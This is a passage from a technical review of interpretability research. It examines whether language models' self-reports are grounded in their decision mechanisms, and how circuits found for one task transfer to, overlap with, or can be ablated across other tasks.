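It also means the cosine may largely measure a difference in depth, since a score in layer 49 can't match one in layer 38. Shuffling the scores among sites of the same type within each layer, as in the baseline from the previous section, would show how much of the similarity depends on the two tasks using the same outputs within a layer.

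The result depends heavily on the number of integration steps:

| Steps | Difference in mean similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.36 |

The researchers would have found no clear difference between the groups if they had used a single gradient. The estimate triples between three and four steps, then falls slightly with each further step. Atkinson and colleagues conclude that it stabilises by four steps. This is reasonable given how wide the intervals are, but a run with 15 or 20 steps would help confirm it.

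The jump may occur because the KL divergence changes fastest while the adapter is still weak. The lowest scale is 0.17 with three steps and 0.125 with four, so three steps could miss much of the change. The scores should add up to the total change in KL divergence between the adapter being off and on, which takes only two forward passes to measure. A large gap between the three-step sum and the measured change would show that the early estimates were inaccurate.

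### Activating one task's matrices for the other

Atkinson and colleagues also tested the scores with a real intervention. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their total score on one task, activated only the top k, and tested the model on the other task. The checkpoint underneath stayed fully active. They measured the recovered share of the adapter's effect as

1 − KL(full adapter ∥ top k matrices) / KL(full adapter ∥ no matrices)

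Inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as accurate ones to recover a given share. This is good evidence that the scores identify matrices with real effects on both tasks.

The random baseline complicates the comparison because randomly chosen matrices also recovered more of the effect in accurate reporters. The researchers consider this consistent with greater sharing between the tasks. But a random choice doesn't use either task's scores, so how well it restores self-reports depends only on how the adapter produces self-reports, and likewise for decisions. The baseline therefore suggests that the two groups also differ within each task. Perhaps the effect in accurate reporters is spread over more matrices, so almost any selection restores some of it.

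Part of the 8- to 12-fold advantage could have the same cause. A fairer comparison would divide the recovery on the other task by the recovery on the task used for the ranking. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio like this to compare two sets of attention heads.

Random matrices may also be too weak a control, because they can come from layers that matter for neither task. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) recommends controls that match the selected components in layer, type and general importance. In one of its experiments, models read a hint that named a wrong answer, and the aim was to find a direction in their activations that carried the hint into their later explanations. In one model, changing this direction had a much larger effect than changing a random direction with matching geometry,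 but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

For the adapters, a similar control would rank the matrices by another character's scores on the same checkpoint. If that ranking worked equally well, the shared matrices would be where that checkpoint stores preferences in general. The reports could still be grounded, but the similarity would be evidence more about the checkpoint than about the individual adapter.

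### Separating accuracy from the checkpoint

All the accurate reporters come from checkpoint 3000, and all the inaccurate ones come from checkpoint 1000. The 32 pairs cover 32 characters but only these two checkpoints, both from the same training run. The interval of 0.16 to 0.36 therefore describes how much the difference varies across characters, not across training runs. Anything else that changed between the two checkpoints could have raised the similarity, even if it didn't make the reports more accurate. Removing the filters doesn't solve this problem, because the checkpoints stay the same.

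A test within one model avoids the problem. Atkinson and colleagues took checkpoint 1000, whose self-report accuracy is low on average but varies a lot between characters. They scored its own adapter for each of the 100 characters, with no small adapters on top. The correlation between attribution similarity and self-report accuracy was 0.197 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.375), so similarity accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. They describe this as "a sign of life rather than a standalone finding".

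The true relationship could be stronger, because both measures are noisy. Each character's self-report accuracy is a correlation across only five attributes. If the reported weights were unrelated to the weights the model used, about 5% of characters would still get a correlation above 0.8 by chance. If each measure had a reliability of 0.5, the previous section's noise correction would raise the correlation from 0.197 to 0.39.

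The checkpoint's adapter also contains everything the model learned about the task and the other 99 characters. The small adapters were designed to leave most of this out, so their similarities may be more informative. But only the within-model test separates accuracy from the choice of checkpoint, and its result is barely distinguishable from zero.

More checkpoints would provide a better test. Atkinson and colleagues trained several versions of Gemma-4-31B in separate runs, some with high self-report accuracy and some with low. If attribution similarity also distinguished the high-accuracy versions from the low-accuracy ones, its link with accuracy would be much more convincing.

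### How much a high or low similarity tells us

Atkinson and colleagues write that high similarity is "sufficient evidence for faithfulness", while low similarity is not strong evidence against it. The spread of the scores supports such an asymmetry. If we again treat both distributions as normal, about 56% of accurate reporters and 1% of inaccurate ones would score above 0.3, while about 18% of accurate reporters and 58% of inaccurate ones would score below 0.1. A score above 0.3 would therefore multiply the odds that a model reports accurately by about 40, and a score below 0.1 would divide them by about three.

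The factor of 40 depends on the tail of a distribution of just 32 inaccurate reporters. Even if none of them scored above a given threshold, up to about 9% of similar adapters might. The factor also applies only to adapters like these, and a threshold from one pair of checkpoints may not work for another model or kind of report.

"Sufficient" is also too strong because the scores measure how much each part of the adapter moves the model towards its own final answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model reads its stored preferences from the same place that drives its choices, but reverses every sign when it reports them. Its attribution similarity could be high, but its self-report accuracy would be −1.

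This is somewhat plausible, because the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 ended training with clearly negative self-report accuracy. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that these models store preferences only in later layers, in a form that produces misleading reports. Measuring these models' attribution similarity would test the claim directly.

Low similarity has several possible explanations, including the self-report's longer output and noise in the scores. Atkinson and colleagues also suggest that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through a mechanism unrelated to its choices.

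Attribution similarity can't confirm this by itself. If we call accurate reporters grounded when their similarity is high and confabulators when it is low, no result could count against the measure. To separate the cases, the researchers could switch off the matrices that matter most for an adapter's decisions and see whether its reports stay accurate. The reports should stay accurate if the adapter is a confabulator and get worse along with its choices if it is grounded.

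One advantage of the method is that it doesn't require checking whether the report is true. Atkinson and colleagues note that it would work even if the report were in an obfuscated format or an unfamiliar language. It would still require knowing which tokens carry the report, because it measures the KL divergence only at those positions.

### Causal bypassing

Fine-tuning may produce accurate reports without making them depend on the preferences they describe. Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe the general problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. To test introspection, researchers change a model's internal state and check whether its report changes too. But the same intervention may alter the report by a route that bypasses the state. For example, training a model to take risks might also teach it the fact "I am risk-seeking". If the model later stopped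 preferring risk, it would still describe itself as risk-seeking.

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their own experiment, since the training might, as a side effect, have taught the model to report the weights accurately. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) agree in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports may come from stored facts about the model's preferences rather than from monitoring its decisions.

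Morris and Plunkett thought one kind of experiment avoided the problem. A researcher at Anthropic had added the activation pattern for a concept to a Claude model's internal state, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A concept such as "all caps" has nothing to do with being injected, so it seemed unlikely to make the model say "yes" directly.

A reader commenting on *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* objected that the injection might push the model toward talking about the concept, and that saying "yes" would let it do so. In a follow-up, the prompt invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so saying "no" would also let it talk about the concept. The results were similar. The reader accepted this as decent evidence but still wanted more experiments.

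Attribution similarity can test for one form of bypassing. If training stored the preferences twice, once for choices and once for reports, in different parts of the adapter, the similarity should be low. A high similarity makes such separate copies less likely. It can't rule out two copies that share the same sites and outputs, because an attribution score measures how much an output matters but not what information it carries.

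Choices and reports can also depend on the same adapter weights without the model examining how it makes choices. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose safe or risky options and found that the adapter mostly added a vector in one fixed direction to the activations. For the safe version, the tokens closest to this direction included "lowering" and "cautious". Adding such a vector was enough to change both the model's choices and its descriptions of itself. The safe version's adapter seems to affect both by pushing the whole model towards the idea of caution.

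A shared cause is enough for grounding if the report describes a stored preference, because changing the preference changes both the choice and the report. It is not enough if the report describes how the model weighed the attributes while making a particular decision. The self-report prompt in this experiment is about how the model weighted the attributes "while making your decision", but the model hasn't made a decision in that conversation, so the experiment can support the claim about stored preferences much better than the claim about a particular decision. A single direction such as caution also seems less likely to explain five separate numbers than to explain a general attitude to risk.

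Tang and colleagues show that bypassing is a real problem in trained models. They trained hundreds of models to report simple internal quantities, such as the activation of one neuron. Ordinary training produced accurate reports on new text. But when they replaced the neuron's activation with another value, the reports often didn't match the new value, because the models had learned to predict the activation from other information. Reports on late-layer neurons were no better than chance at positions before the final token.

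Training on replaced values fixed most of these failures. The results also fit the layer peaks in the preference experiment, since signals in late layers were the hardest to report. This test changes the reported quantity itself, which an attribution score does not do.

The same approach could work for the preference adapters. A researcher could train two adapters for Prometheus that differ only in the weight on noise, then transfer the layer-38 contribution from one to the other. If the choices and the reported weight changed by similar amounts, the stored preference would be causing both. If only the choices changed, the report would have another source, even if the attribution similarity were high.

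## Running one task's circuit on another task

Atkinson and colleagues tested their scores by activating one task's most important adapter matrices and measuring the model on the other task. The same test works for circuits in an ordinary model. A researcher finds the circuit for task B, gives the model prompts from task A, and corrupts everything outside B's circuit. Cross-task faithfulness is the share of the model's performance on A that remains. It depends on what the shared parts can do rather than how many there are.

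### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Choose the edges of task B's circuit, for example those with the largest absolute EAP-IG scores.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt from task A and save the activations.
3. Run it on the matching clean prompt from task A. On every edge outside B's circuit, replace the sender's output with the saved corrupted value.
4. Measure task A's metric.

The score for B's circuit on task A is

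F(A, B) = (metric on A with B's circuit − metric on corrupted A) / (metric on clean A − metric on corrupted A)

If A and B are the same task, the test measures ordinary circuit faithfulness. Only the list of edges comes from task B. The activations all come from task A's own prompts, as *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* points out, so the test differs from patching activations from one task into another, which Desai and Pendharkar did with their counting tasks.

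An edge inside the circuit carries whatever its sender computes during this run, and the sender may receive corrupted inputs. If all the edges into a head are outside the circuit, the head can only pass on corrupted information, even if every edge out of it is inside. A circuit therefore needs unbroken paths from the prompt to the output.

For a numerical example, take a task from Hanna and colleagues in which GPT-2 small continues "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". The corrupted prompt names a different capital, and the metric is the logit of the right country minus the logit of the other one. It averages 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones. Suppose it is 1.00 when only another task's circuit stays clean. The cross-task faithfulness is

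(1.00 + 6.72) / (6.12 + 6.72) = 0.60

A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the circuit does half the task. Here it would put the metric at −0.30, so the model would slightly prefer the wrong country. In the same study's version of indirect object identification, the corrupted prompt replaces the repeated name with a third one, and the metric falls from 3.80 to 0.03, so a score of 0.5 would leave a difference of 1.9 in favour of the right name. It helps to report the metric alongside the score.

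### Scores that mislead

When the clean and corrupted metrics are close together, the score has a small denominator, so a small change in the metric moves the score a lot. In GPT-2 small, the gap is 1.27 for Greater-Than but only 0.28 for hypernymy, where the model names the category a thing belongs to, such as "gems" for diamonds. Both tasks use a difference in probability as the metric, and a change of 0.05 in it moves the score by 0.04 on Greater-Than and by 0.18 on hypernymy.

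The problem gets worse when the ratio is calculated for each prompt pair and then averaged, as in the formula from *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*. Suppose a circuit recovers 2 on a pair with a gap of 4, and 0.3 on a pair with a gap of 0.1. The ratios are 0.5 and 3, so their average is 1.75. *Induction Meets Biology* averages the metrics before dividing, which would give 2.3 / 4.1 = 0.56.

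Researchers sometimes also divide F(A, B) by F(A, A), the score of task A's own circuit, which another task's circuit can hardly be expected to beat. The result is hard to interpret if task A's own circuit scores poorly. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for finding the first term to calculate in an expression scores only 0.24 on its own task, and the hypernymy circuit scores 0.26 on the same task. Dividing gives 1.08, which looks like perfect transfer even though both circuits lose about three quarters of the performance.

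Dividing by the score of a task's own circuit can also understate transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the subject–verb agreement circuit outperforms the full model on its own task, with a score of 1.60. The circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" scores 0.94 on subject–verb agreement, so it recovers nearly all of the full model's performance, but dividing by 1.60 reduces its score to 0.59.

Large circuits have an advantage, since the whole model counts as a circuit and scores 1 on every task. Fixing the size doesn't remove this advantage, because tasks differ in how many edges they require. With 2.5% of the edges in Qwen3-8B, the circuit for writing an expression out in words scores 0.98 on its own task and 0.48 on calculating the expression's value, where the calculation circuit itself scores only 0.60. When the researchers used the smallest circuit that scored above 0.85 on its own task, the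 writing-out circuit transferred less well. They suggest that the larger version included unnecessary edges.

A useful control is to run matched random circuits, like those in the overlap baseline, on the target task. A cross-task score means more if it is well above the random circuits' scores.

### An early case in GPT-2 Medium

In 2023, Merullo and colleagues found the best-known example of two tasks sharing a circuit, using a different kind of test. They compared indirect object identification with a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt for the second task starts with one worked example, which shows that the answer should be a colour. It then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's colour.

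They used path patching on GPT-2 Medium and worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affect the answer, then for heads that affect where those heads attend, and then for heads that supply the information that determines where they attend. They kept the top 2% of heads at each stage, and the resulting circuits had the 78% overlap described earlier.

Like the name circuit, the colour circuit begins with heads that detect a repeated word and ends with mover heads that copy the answer. Instead of inhibition heads, it has three "content gatherer" heads, which identify the object the question is about and direct the mover heads to its colour. Stopping these three heads from attending to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, about the same as guessing randomly among three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers had no effect.

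GPT-2 Medium always answered the colour question with one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of picking out the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

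The intervention is useful mainly as evidence about how the heads are connected. It requires knowing the right answer, so it doesn't show that the model could have solved the task by itself. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit, so they seem to respond to inhibition in the same way in both tasks. Changing only the negative mover head raised accuracy to 78.1%, but this is weaker evidence of a shared circuit, because that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

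Some pairs of tasks share less. A circuit for naming a country's capital had 16 components. Only four of them, all mover heads, were also in the name and colour circuits. The rest of the computation happened mostly in MLP blocks, which had almost no role in the other two circuits.

The overlap was also smaller in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the important heads in both models were still mover heads. This analysis covered only the last stage of the circuits, so it can't show whether the earlier stages also diverged.

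### How well overlap predicts transfer

Hanna and colleagues tested directly whether circuits that overlap more also transfer better. For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, they took the smallest circuit they had found that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. Three of the tasks were variants of others, added to ensure that some circuits would transfer. Two were versions of Greater-Than, one about prices and one with a rising sequence of numbers, and the third asked for a country's capital instead of a capital's country.

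Cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with the Jaccard overlap of components and 0.83 with the overlap of edges. Component overlap explained 74% of the variation in cross-task faithfulness, and adding edge overlap didn't improve the prediction.

These correlations depend heavily on the pairs with very low or very high overlap. Most pairs of tasks had little overlap and almost no transfer, while a few near-identical tasks had a lot of both. For the pairs in between, overlap predicted transfer poorly. Hypernymy and the capital-to-country task had a component overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit scored 0.61 on the capital-to-country task, but the capital-to-country circuit scored only 0.2 on hypernymy. The price and sequence versions of Greater-Than had a similar overlap, 0.64, and their circuits transferred well in both directions.

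Jaccard overlap is symmetric, so it can't predict whether one task's circuit will work better on a second task than the second task's circuit works on the first. Hanna and colleagues also tried a directional measure, the share of the target task's circuit that the other circuit contains. It correctly showed that the large hypernymy circuit covers many others, but it overstated the similarity of some pairs, including hypernymy and Greater-Than.

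Even within one task, high overlap doesn't guarantee high faithfulness, because a circuit can contain most of the known components and still lack a crucial edge. The smallest plain edge attribution patching circuit that contained at least 90% of the known components for indirect object identification had a faithfulness of 0. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of 0.51.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, found that circuits with more overlap sometimes transferred less well between tasks. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to perform ten edits on strings of symbols. They found each circuit by learning which neurons to keep, balancing a small circuit against a close match to the full model's output. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end had Jaccard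 overlaps of 0.36 to 0.42 with each other, but none got more than 27% of the answers right on either of the other two tasks. The circuit for repeating a string twice had an overlap of only 0.27 with the copying circuit, but it copied strings correctly 90% of the time.

### Tasks of the same kind

If a model has a general mechanism for grammar or arithmetic, circuits should transfer better within such a domain than between domains. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) tested this in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It followed up on evidence that the human brain handles language separately from reasoning. The formal tasks tested whether a model gets the form of language right, including verb agreement, word categories and the plurals of made-up words. The functional tasks involved using language to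 recall facts, compare numbers or keep track of objects.

Edge overlap hardly distinguished the two groups. Median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for both functional pairs and mixed pairs. Every circuit included all the model's MLP blocks, and most of the edges common to all the circuits connected MLP blocks. Leaving out these common edges at least halved the size of the circuits but reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

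Cross-task faithfulness separated the formal and functional tasks better. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks. When circuits from one group were run on tasks from the other, the medians for the two directions were 0.01 and 0.05. When the researchers clustered the tasks by which circuits performed them best, the five formal tasks formed their own group. The separation was even clearer when the circuits were made of whole components or neurons instead of edges.

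A typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task, so the medians are evidence of a relative difference, but not of a single grammar circuit that can do all five tasks.

In pilot experiments, the researchers also tested attribution similarity by comparing full lists of edge scores, using cosine similarity among other measures. They got very similar values for all the circuits, and suspect this is because EAP and EAP-IG estimate effect sizes poorly. Cross-task faithfulness partly avoids this problem because it uses the scores only to choose the edges, then measures the effect with a real intervention.

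*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (October 2026) compared language and arithmetic more finely, using ten tasks and five models. It varied the wording and the required operation separately. For example, the model might calculate "2 * 1 + 3", do the same calculation written in words, or write the expression out in words without calculating it. The table gives some of the scores for Qwen3-8B, before they are divided by a task's own score. Each circuit contains the top 2.5% of edges.

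| Circuit | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Writing out an expression | Verb agreement | Pronoun gender | Hypernymy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Writing out an expression | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
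| Pronoun gender | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Hypernymy | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The circuits for sums written in digits and sums written in words are almost interchangeable, so the model doesn't seem to need a separate circuit for each notation. The researchers conclude that the circuits for arithmetic and language are largely separate. This is clear in one direction, because the two calculation circuits recover almost nothing on the three language tasks.

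The evidence is weaker in the other direction. The language circuits score between 0.23 and 0.29 on sums, up to about half the calculation circuits' scores. The hypernymy circuit scores higher on sums than on verb agreement or pronoun gender, although those are also language tasks. Perhaps the language circuits include some general-purpose parts, like the MLP blocks that appeared in every circuit in the study of formal and functional tasks. Comparing them with random circuits of the same size would help to test this.

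The study also looked for a shared ability to parse. One task was to identify which term of an expression to calculate first, and another was to identify the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. In Qwen3-8B, each circuit did poorly on the other task, with scores of 0.14 and 0.18. But the circuits for verb agreement, pronoun gender and hypernymy scored between 0.31 and 0.35 on the arithmetic task, which is puzzling if arithmetic and language are separate.

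The metric may partly explain this result, because it scored only the first token of the answer (the "2" in "2 * 5"). When the researchers scored the whole answer, these three language circuits did worse on arithmetic parsing. A metric that covers only part of an answer can therefore make transfer look better than it is.

The researchers grouped tasks by how well each task's circuit did on all ten tasks. The groupings were very similar in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. The grouping in Llama-3.1-8B was less similar to those in the other models, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.59.

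### Transfer in one direction

Transfer can work in only one direction if one task includes the other. Repeating a string involves copying it and then starting again, a step that copying doesn't need. Consistent with this, Mondorf and colleagues found that their repeat circuit could copy, while their copy circuit never repeated a string correctly. Similarly, the circuit for swapping the first and last symbols copied strings correctly 65% of the time, while the copy circuit swapped them correctly only 16% of the time.

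An average score can hide the copy circuit's failures on the swap task. Its output distribution matched the full model's fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But copying and swapping give the same symbols except at the two ends, and on the tokens that differ, the score was only 0.01. Comparisons of tasks with long outputs should therefore include a separate score for the tokens where the two tasks require different answers.

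The design of this experiment may also have made transfer harder. Mondorf and colleagues replaced the activations of neurons outside a circuit with their averages on that circuit's own task, rather than with activations from corrupted prompts, and kept these averages when they tested the circuit on another task. When they tested the copy circuit on swapping, the averages came from copying prompts, so they may have pushed the model towards copying. The standard test avoids this by taking its corrupted activations from the target task.

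*Induction Meets Biology* gives a natural example of one task that seems to include another. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and some stretches of a chain occur twice. The two copies may be identical or differ because of mutations. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy and studied how ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences, predicts it from the other copy. They compared random sequences containing exact repeats, natural proteins containing exact repeats, and natural proteins containing approximate repeats.

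The circuit for approximate repeats contained most of the components in the circuits for the two kinds of exact repeat, and scored above 1 on both of those tasks. The circuits for exact repeats didn't fully recover performance on approximate ones. The researchers conclude that the model uses a core mechanism for all three tasks and adds to it for approximate repeats. This is plausible, because they also found neurons that respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids, which would help the model match copies that have mutated.

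Circuit size may explain part of the asymmetry. The approximate-repeat circuit needed about 17% of the model's components to reach 85% faithfulness, while the others needed about 14%. The cross-task scores are also relative to each task's own circuit, so a score above 1 means only that the larger circuit scored higher than a smaller one. Enlarging the exact-repeat circuits to 17% would test this. If they still failed on approximate repeats, size alone couldn't explain the asymmetry.

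The same doubt applies to the hypernymy circuit in GPT-2 small, which was much larger than the others and had moderate scores even on verb agreement and gender bias. Hypernymy and the capital task both involve retrieving a property of a word, so they likely do share some circuitry. But the difference between 0.61 and 0.2 doesn't show that naming a category includes naming a country.

### What success shows

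If B's circuit scores highly on task A, its edges are enough to perform A when the rest of the network has corrupted activations. This is stronger evidence than overlap, because it rules out the possibility that the shared parts are individually important but can't work together. The result is still limited, because the circuit only has to carry what differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. On Greater-Than, it has to carry the starting year but not the fact that the answer is a two-digit number.

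A high score also doesn't show that the model normally uses B's circuit to perform A. A large circuit for B might contain two routes to the answer, one for each task, that share no important parts. The score can be high because the circuit leaves out parts that normally work against the right answer on A, a limitation that Hanna and colleagues acknowledge in their study of formal and functional tasks. Removing B's circuit and measuring how much performance on A drops tests whether the model needs that circuit for A.

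To look for separate routes, a researcher could run only the edges that the two circuits share. If these edges are enough for both tasks, the extra edges in B's circuit can't be responsible for the transfer. Using the same edges on both tasks would also keep the result from depending on which circuit is larger.

### What failure shows

A low score shows that B's circuit lacks something that A needs, but not how much. Suppose A depends on ten edges, and B's circuit contains nine of them. If the ten edges form a single chain, the missing edge blocks the information and the score is 0. If they run in parallel and have equal effects, the same overlap gives a score of about 0.9.

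Two tasks can also use the same intermediate result but require different outputs. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* compared a circuit for calculating an expression with a circuit for naming the first term to calculate, and each did poorly on the other's task. The researchers suggest that models may not parse an expression step by step before calculating it, and may instead rely on memorised answers or a collection of rules of thumb. The result could also arise if a model works out which term comes first without using the parts that would put this term into words. The calculation circuit would then identify the term but fail to name it.

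To find out what B's circuit is missing, you can add edges from A's circuit, starting with the most important, until the score recovers. The circuits are probably closely related if two or three edges are enough, but probably not if it takes most of A's circuit.

Combining circuits can have surprising results, however. When Mondorf and colleagues merged the circuits for repeating and reversing a string, the merged circuit could perform a third task, copying the string and doubling its last symbol, with 78% accuracy, compared with 6% and 0% for the two circuits alone. But its accuracy on reversing was only 10%, compared with 96% for the reversing circuit, even though it contained every neuron of that circuit. The extra neurons, or the average activations taken from the repeat task, must have interfered, so a circuit can fail at a task even when it contains all the parts the task needs.

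## Why two tasks can share components without sharing a method

Cross-task faithfulness measures what a circuit can do when the rest of the model has corrupted activations. The opposite test is to remove the circuit and measure what the model can no longer do. If tasks A and B share a method that few other tasks use, removing B's circuit should harm A much more than removing an unrelated task's circuit does. If removing any task's circuit harms every task about equally, the shared components are probably ones the model needs for almost everything.

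### Removing one task's circuit and testing another

Li and Subramani ran this test on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of science exam questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found circuits with both EAP-IG and RelP, once for heads and MLP blocks and once for individual MLP neurons:

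1. Score every unit on each prompt and select the top 10%.
2. Keep the units that reach the top 10% on at least half of a task's prompts. These form the task's circuit.
3. Set the circuit's outputs to zero and measure how far accuracy falls on each of the six tasks.

The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when one of the other five circuits is removed. The table gives the average gap in percentage points. The last column gives the results when the outputs are replaced with their averages over corrupted prompts instead of with zero.

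| Units | Attribution method | Gap with zeros | Gap with averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

When circuits are made up of whole components, removing another task's circuit damages performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own. With RelP, the gap between the two is about 13 points in the two Gemma models and between −1 and 1.1 in the other three, so the average describes neither group well.

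The size of the component circuits explains part of this result. The addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B includes all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so removing it would make the model fail at almost any task. Smaller circuits can be more specific. When each circuit contains only the top 1% of components, removing the addition circuit harms addition more than removing the other circuits does in most of the models. The near-zero gap is therefore good evidence that large component circuits aren't specific to one task, but weaker evidence that no individual component is specific.

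### The components that all six circuits share

Li and Subramani separated the components shared by each pair of circuits from those found in only one, then removed each set separately to see which removal did more harm. Removing the shared components did the most harm on every task except addition. Removing the components found in only one circuit usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as that circuit's own task. These components may be noise from the attribution method, or they may help with the task without being enough to support it.

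Addition was the clear exception. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit reduced the model's accuracy on addition by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks. So a test at this level can detect specialised components.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits share 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work such as storing knowledge and converting tokens into a usable form, but they did not test this. They did examine where the other three components, all attention heads, attend from the end of the prompt.

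One of these heads, in layer 4, sends 76% of its attention to the marker that begins the text and 10% to the body of the prompt. Many models have heads like this, called attention sinks, which attend to the first token whatever the text contains. They are easy to mistake for part of a task's circuit. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), a search based on attention patterns ranked such heads as the top candidates, but removing the candidates one at a time showed that these heads were not part of the circuit.

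A head in layer 15 sends 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% to the names in indirect object identification. It seems to pick out whichever words the task depends on. We could call this a shared method only in the sense that adding two numbers and choosing a name both start with finding the relevant words. These attention figures don't show how the model does the sum.

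Tasks can also share components because they have the same answer format. With RelP, the circuits for the colour question and the two ARC tasks, all multiple-choice, overlap by 0.46 to 0.86. The corrupted prompts for these tasks keep the question but reorder the options, which changes the correct letter but not the correct answer. Attribution patching can therefore trace how the model selects the letter, but not how it works out which answer is correct. These circuits could overlap heavily even if the model works out the answers in completely different ways.

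### Several features in one component

A component can be important for two tasks because it holds a different signal for each. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. If two tasks rely on different features in the same head or MLP block, their circuits will share that component even if the tasks have nothing else in common.

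Suppose a component outputs two numbers and stores three features as directions 120 degrees apart. Task A uses the feature (−0.5, 0.87) and task B uses (−0.5, −0.87). If each task's activation change and gradient both lie along its feature, multiplying the change by the gradient entry by entry gives (0.25, 0.75) for both tasks. Their attribution similarity is therefore 1, although the cosine between the two features is −0.5.

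Giving each entry its own score doesn't help in this example, because both features depend on the same two entries to the same degree. The features differ in whether the entries change in the same direction or in opposite directions, and the multiplication removes that information.

### Different signals on different prompts

Even when a component has the same general role in two tasks, the information it carries can differ. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about a small network, such as whether an arrow runs from A to B, and changed only the question. When they added a fixed vector to the early activations of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the models answered questions about fact 1 as if they were about fact 2. This happened on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers.

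Mohapatra and Bassett tracked two attention heads in each model during the switch. The heads responded mainly to fact 1 before the switch, and afterwards the share of their response that came from fact 2 rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma and by 69 and 92 in Qwen. A list of important heads could include both heads for each question without showing this change. However, the two heads are only a small part of the mechanism, because restoring either one's original output undid less than 2% of the change in the answer.

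Two tasks can use different signals and still share a method, since reading fact 1 and reading fact 2 could easily be the same operation with a different target. Stronger evidence for different methods comes from two questions that require different operations: whether an arrow runs directly from A to C, and whether a path runs from A to C through B. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, a small change to one head had more than twice as much influence on a later head for the direct question as for the path question. So the same component can affect the rest of the network differently depending on the task.

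The study also reports that the pattern of these influences changed more between tasks than ordinary importance scores did, in all four models it tested this way. This comparison is less convincing because a single late site accounted for at least 97.8% of the squared size of each importance profile, so the profile could hardly change. When the researchers compared only the attention heads, the result held in two models and reversed in the other two.

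Signals can differ even within one task. In indirect object identification, the name that appears twice can come either first or second in the opening pair. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compared the two arrangements in GPT-2 small. One name mover head had the same high-level role in both, but some of its signals had a negative cosine similarity across the two arrangements. Another head's signals matched almost one to one. Yang and colleagues report that a head used in several tasks often produces different outputs in each. By contrast, 73% of the heads they found for a task were shared between two styles of prompt and produced the same outputs in both.

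### What smaller units gain and lose

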